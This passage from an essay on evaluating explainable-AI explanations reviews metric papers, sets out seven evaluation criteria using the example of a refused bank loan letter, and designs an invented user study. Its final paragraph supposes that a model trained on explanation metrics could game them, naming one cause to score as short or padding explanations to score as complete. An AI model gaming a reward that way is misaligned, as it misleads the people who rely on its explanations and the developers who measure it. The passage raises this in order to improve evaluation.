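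*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites an argument that ratings and tests of mental models are poor guides to how well people and an AI system work together. Shymanski still measured satisfaction and comprehension, because the explanations were not meant to improve teamwork, which seems reasonable. Dana doesn't work with the bank's program either. She needs to find mistakes in her records and plan her next application, so a test of her letter should measure how well it helps her do both.

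### What researchers measure now

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve properties that an evaluation should cover, called the "Co-12".

| Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the explanation is true to the model |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behavior it covers |
| Consistency | Whether the same input always gets the same explanation |
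| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | Whether it separates this result from other possible results |
| Covariate complexity | How complicated its features are |
| Compactness | How short it is |
| Composition | How it is laid out |
| Confidence | Whether it gives accurate information about uncertainty |
| Context | Whether it suits the reader's needs |
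| Coherence | Whether it fits what the reader already knows |
| Controllability | Whether the reader can interact with it |

Earlier sections called correctness "soundness". More complete explanations are usually less compact, so a designer who accepts the whole list still has to decide how much of one quality to give up for the other.

Nauta and colleagues used the list to review more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods at major AI conferences over seven years. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked convincing. Only a fifth tested the method with users.

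Researchers can measure several of the properties without users. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on explaining how programs classify time series, measures correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence this way. It measures coherence by how much different explanation methods agree, but two methods can agree on an explanation that makes no sense to the reader.

Health care has more user studies, but they have gaps too. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in May 2024 and found 274 seemingly relevant papers on health-care applications. They kept 82. Of the rest, 84 had no user study, 39 had not evaluated the explanation itself, and 18 had tested people without the relevant knowledge, such as non-medical volunteers judging predictions of breast cancer.

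Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues write that most papers on explainable AI still measure understanding, trust and performance, and that researchers don't agree on how to define what they measure. They describe an earlier review by Löfström and colleagues, which recommended four widely accepted measures: performance, appropriate trust, satisfaction and fidelity to the model. None of these would directly measure whether readers know what an explanation has left out.

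### When software treats short as good

Findings about readers also shape automatic metrics, which can score thousands of explanations without human raters. Two papers from 2026 show how much can go wrong in turning these findings into metrics.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain image classifiers with small sets of visual concepts. An abductive explanation is a smallest set that keeps the classifier's label the same when the researchers erase every other concept. A contrastive explanation, as they define it, is a smallest set that changes the label when they erase it.

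They score these explanations partly by length, based on the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues. From it they take an upper limit of 32 concepts, a preference for fewer than 16, and the highest accuracy at 8. To score a given length, they add up the share of images that each explanation of that length or shorter applies to, then divide by the total number of explanations. Most of their explanations had eight concepts or fewer, and they conclude that their method matches the range where people are most accurate.

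The experiment doesn't support that range. Ramaswamy's participants did about as well with 32 concepts as with 8, and the most popular number was 16. They also had to mark which concepts appeared in a photograph, which is a different task from reading that a classifier relied on "taxi".

The explanations are also short partly because of how Canizales and colleagues searched for them. One of their three search methods stopped at two concepts. For one of the erasure techniques, that method found most of the contrastive explanations in the main examples, and these were among the shortest by the paper's score.

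A length score also ignores an explanation's content. One of the most widely applicable explanations for satellite pictures of annual crops consisted of the single concept "fairy", which is as short as an explanation can be. It might be useful to a developer because it suggests that something is wrong with the classifier or with the way the researchers identified concepts, not because it is short. Canizales and colleagues separately used a language model to judge whether the concepts were relevant, but they did not test the explanations on readers.

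Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, compare types of counterfactual on the premise that people generally prefer short explanations. In their example, a program decides where to take a friend and picks the beach whenever the day is hot. A necessary reason for the beach is that the day is hot, since the program would pick something else at any other temperature. Sufficient reasons against the beach list the alternatives: the program would not have picked it if the day had been mild, or if it had been freezing. The program as a whole has one necessary reason and eight sufficient ones. Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, where they exist, "seem more compatible with human preferences".

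The premise that people prefer explanations naming only the key causes is too general. Zemla's readers gave higher ratings to explanations with more causes, and Ahn's participants ranked the complete style first overall, though not for the refused loan. But *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which more complex explanations lowered satisfaction. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, low satisfaction was more common when people found a counterfactual either too simple or too complex. This is unsurprising, since people were rating complexity against what they wanted, but it counts against treating the shortest version as the best.

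Even someone who likes short explanations may want a sufficient reason. Dana's heavy repayments are not a necessary reason for her refusal, because the bank would also have refused her if her repayments had been even heavier. She needs to know how low they would have to be, which a necessary reason leaves out. Amgoud and Cooper acknowledge that necessary reasons don't always exist. They didn't test whether readers prefer necessary reasons or make better use of them.

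Both papers treat shortness as a merit. It would be safer to treat reading effort as a drawback, measure it, and compare it with what readers gain from the explanation.

### Seven things to measure separately

The evidence suggests seven criteria. The last column applies each of them to the letter that names only Dana's missed payments and heavy repayments.

| Criterion | Measurement | Dana's two-factor letter |
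|---|---|---|
| The stated causes are real | Change each one and see whether the output changes | Without the missed payments she scores 620; without the heavy repayments, 615 |
| They answer the question asked | Ask readers what outcome they had in mind, then check that the causes differ between the two cases | If she is thinking of Omar, only the missed payments differ |
| Nothing decisive is missing | Keep the stated causes, neutralize the rest and see whether the output stays the same | She scores 625, so the bank would approve her |
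| Reading effort | Time readers and record where they stop | Seconds to read |
| Task performance | Set questions that have right answers | Would paying off her debts have been enough? |
| Appropriate reliance | Mix right and wrong decisions and count how many of each people accept | Put a wrong record in some files |
| Awareness of what was omitted | Include statements that readers can't judge from the letter | "Her new job made no difference" |

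The test for real causes should track the program's score as well as its decision. If Dana had held her job longer, her score would have risen only to 590 and the decision would have stayed the same, so a test that tracked only the decision would wrongly count her new job as irrelevant. When a system has no score, researchers have to change several factors together.

Changing a factor can also disturb other things, so any test of this kind needs a trial run in which no factor is changed. One erasure technique rebuilt the image's internal representation before erasing anything, and that step alone often changed the labels given by two of Canizales's classifiers. The researchers dropped the technique for those classifiers.

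*EXCODER* uses two checks for completeness. The deletion check removes what the explanation names, which should change the output. The preservation check removes everything else, which should leave the output the same. Dana's letter passes the deletion check, because she would have 655 points without the two stated causes, but it fails the preservation check, as the table shows.

But the second result depends on what "removing" a factor means. If it means deducting no points, the letter fails. If it means deducting what a typical applicant loses on the other ten inputs, say 30 points, Dana would have 595 points and the letter would pass. The bank has to choose a comparison here, as it does when it ranks its reasons, and it should say which one it used.

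A set of causes that is enough in one situation may not be enough in another. Canizales and colleagues assumed that putting an erased concept back would never move the classifier away from its original label. When they tested this for their abductive explanations, the assumption held in 53 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the classifier and the images.

*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is warranted. To test reliance, the bank therefore needs to include wrong decisions as well as right ones. The same review describes a study by Mueller and colleagues that asked participants why an AI system might fail. That question would suit bank employees, who see many decisions and could learn where to look for errors.

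Xuan and colleagues showed how to test whether readers notice omissions, by including "cannot infer" among the answers. If many readers of Dana's letter say that her new job made no difference, the bank could add the sentence "Ten other inputs lowered your score by a further 45 points" and run the test again. This might be the easiest improvement to make, though none of the experiments described earlier tried it on a refusal letter.

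The bank can test whether the causes in a letter are real, and whether any are missing, without asking people to read it. It should run these tests first, so that it doesn't pay people to evaluate false letters.

### A study that separates causes from length

Suppose the bank wants to know how many causes a letter should name, and decides that the letter's main purpose is to help people notice wrong refusals. It recruits volunteers to act as applicants. Each volunteer gets a file of correct personal records and a refusal letter, then decides whether to accept or contest the refusal. Half of the refusals are based on a mistake in the bank's data.

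The study varies the number of root causes (two or five) and, separately, whether the letter includes the steps that connect them to the score. For example, the missed payments put two late marks on the applicant's credit file, and the program deducts 20 points for each. This gives four letters, and a fifth names two root causes but adds dates and amounts until it is as long as the letter that names five without the connecting steps. Zemla's experiment had no version like this fifth letter.

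The bank should spread the mistakes across the twelve inputs in the proportions it finds in real files. If all the mistakes were in inputs that only the longer letters mention, those letters would have a built-in advantage. The bank should also use applicants who missed the cut-off by only a point or two, so that a mistake in almost any input could make the refusal wrong.

Each volunteer sees one letter, as a real applicant would, and makes one decision. The main comparison, which the bank fixes in advance, is between the two letters of equal length. Suppose it wants to detect a difference between 60 and 75 percent correct. It wants an 80 percent chance of finding a difference that size if there is one (80 percent power), and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in either direction if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is:

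n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.675 × 0.325) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25)]² / 0.15² ≈ 152

Here 0.675 is the average of the two success rates and 0.325 is the matching failure rate. The value 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. Five groups of 152 make 760 people. Detecting a difference half as large, 7.5 points, would require about 640 people per group, so a study the size of most of those described earlier could easily miss a difference that small.

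The table gives an invented result.

| Letter | Average rating out of 7 | Correct decisions | Typical reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two causes | 5.8 | 61% | 15 seconds |
| Two causes with connecting steps | 6.0 | 62% | 30 seconds |
| Two causes with dates and amounts | 5.6 | 60% | 30 seconds |
| Five causes | 5.2 | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Five causes with connecting steps | 5.3 | 76% | 55 seconds |

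Readers like two causes with connecting steps best, but they make better decisions with five causes. They may dislike reading five things that count against them. The two letters of equal length differ by 15 points, so the gain comes from the additional causes rather than the extra words. The connecting steps add reading time but barely change the decisions.

Before choosing the plain letter with five causes, the bank should look at correct and wrong refusals separately. Suppose readers of both 30-second letters in the main comparison accepted 80 percent of the correct refusals, but readers given five causes contested 70 percent of the wrong ones and readers given two contested 40 percent. The whole gain would then come from catching mistakes, which is what the bank wanted. If the longer letter had instead made readers more willing to accept every refusal, it would have failed in its main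 purpose, even with a good average. Each percentage rests on only about 76 people per group, so it is less certain than the overall figures.

The result wouldn't show that twelve causes are better than five, or that five would suit someone planning a new application. The bank could also try staged disclosure, giving two causes first and the rest on request, but it would need a sixth group and a record of how many people asked for more.

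### One score or several?

A bank has to send one letter, so it eventually has to weigh the criteria against each other, and using a single score would require it to do so openly. A single score would also make it harder for researchers to test many measures and report only the one that favored their method. Finally, it lets software compare far more versions than people could read.

Which letter gets the higher single score depends on the weights. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the ratings are 83.3 for the best-liked letter, which has two causes and connecting steps, and 70 for the plain letter with five causes. If ratings count for 40 percent of the score and correct decisions for 60 percent, the letter with five causes wins by 73.0 to 70.5. If the two weights are swapped, the letter with two causes wins by 74.8 to 72.0. The bank can't determine from the data which weights are right,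 so the single score mostly reflects a choice the bank made before it started.

A total score can also let a strength offset an unacceptable weakness. A letter that gave a false but pleasant reason might get enough points for ratings and reading time to outscore a letter that gave the true reason.

Some desirable properties of explanations are incompatible. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always provide an explanation, cite only facts of the actual case, and guarantee that any change to the cited facts would change the decision. In their example, a program picks the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading. It would still pick the cinema if only the weather changed to mild, if only the friend's hobby changed to climbing, or if the day were mild and the friend liked skiing. Citing the weather, the hobby, or both therefore can't guarantee that any change to the cited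 facts would change the decision. A score that rewarded all three properties would penalize every possible method for failing to do something impossible.

These objections seem stronger to me than the case for a single score, but they don't require the bank to treat all seven criteria as equally important.

An evaluation team can require every letter to give real causes. Before collecting any data, it can then choose one main measure based on the letter's purpose, and report the other measures alongside it.

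Keeping the measures apart matters even more if developers use them to train a system. Nauta and colleagues suggest that developers could build such metrics into a model's training, so that it learns to be both accurate and easy to interpret. A model rewarded for short explanations could learn to name one cause and stop, while one rewarded for high ratings of completeness could learn to add unnecessary detail. Developers would notice either habit only if they also tested what readers could do with the explanations and kept that test out of the training.
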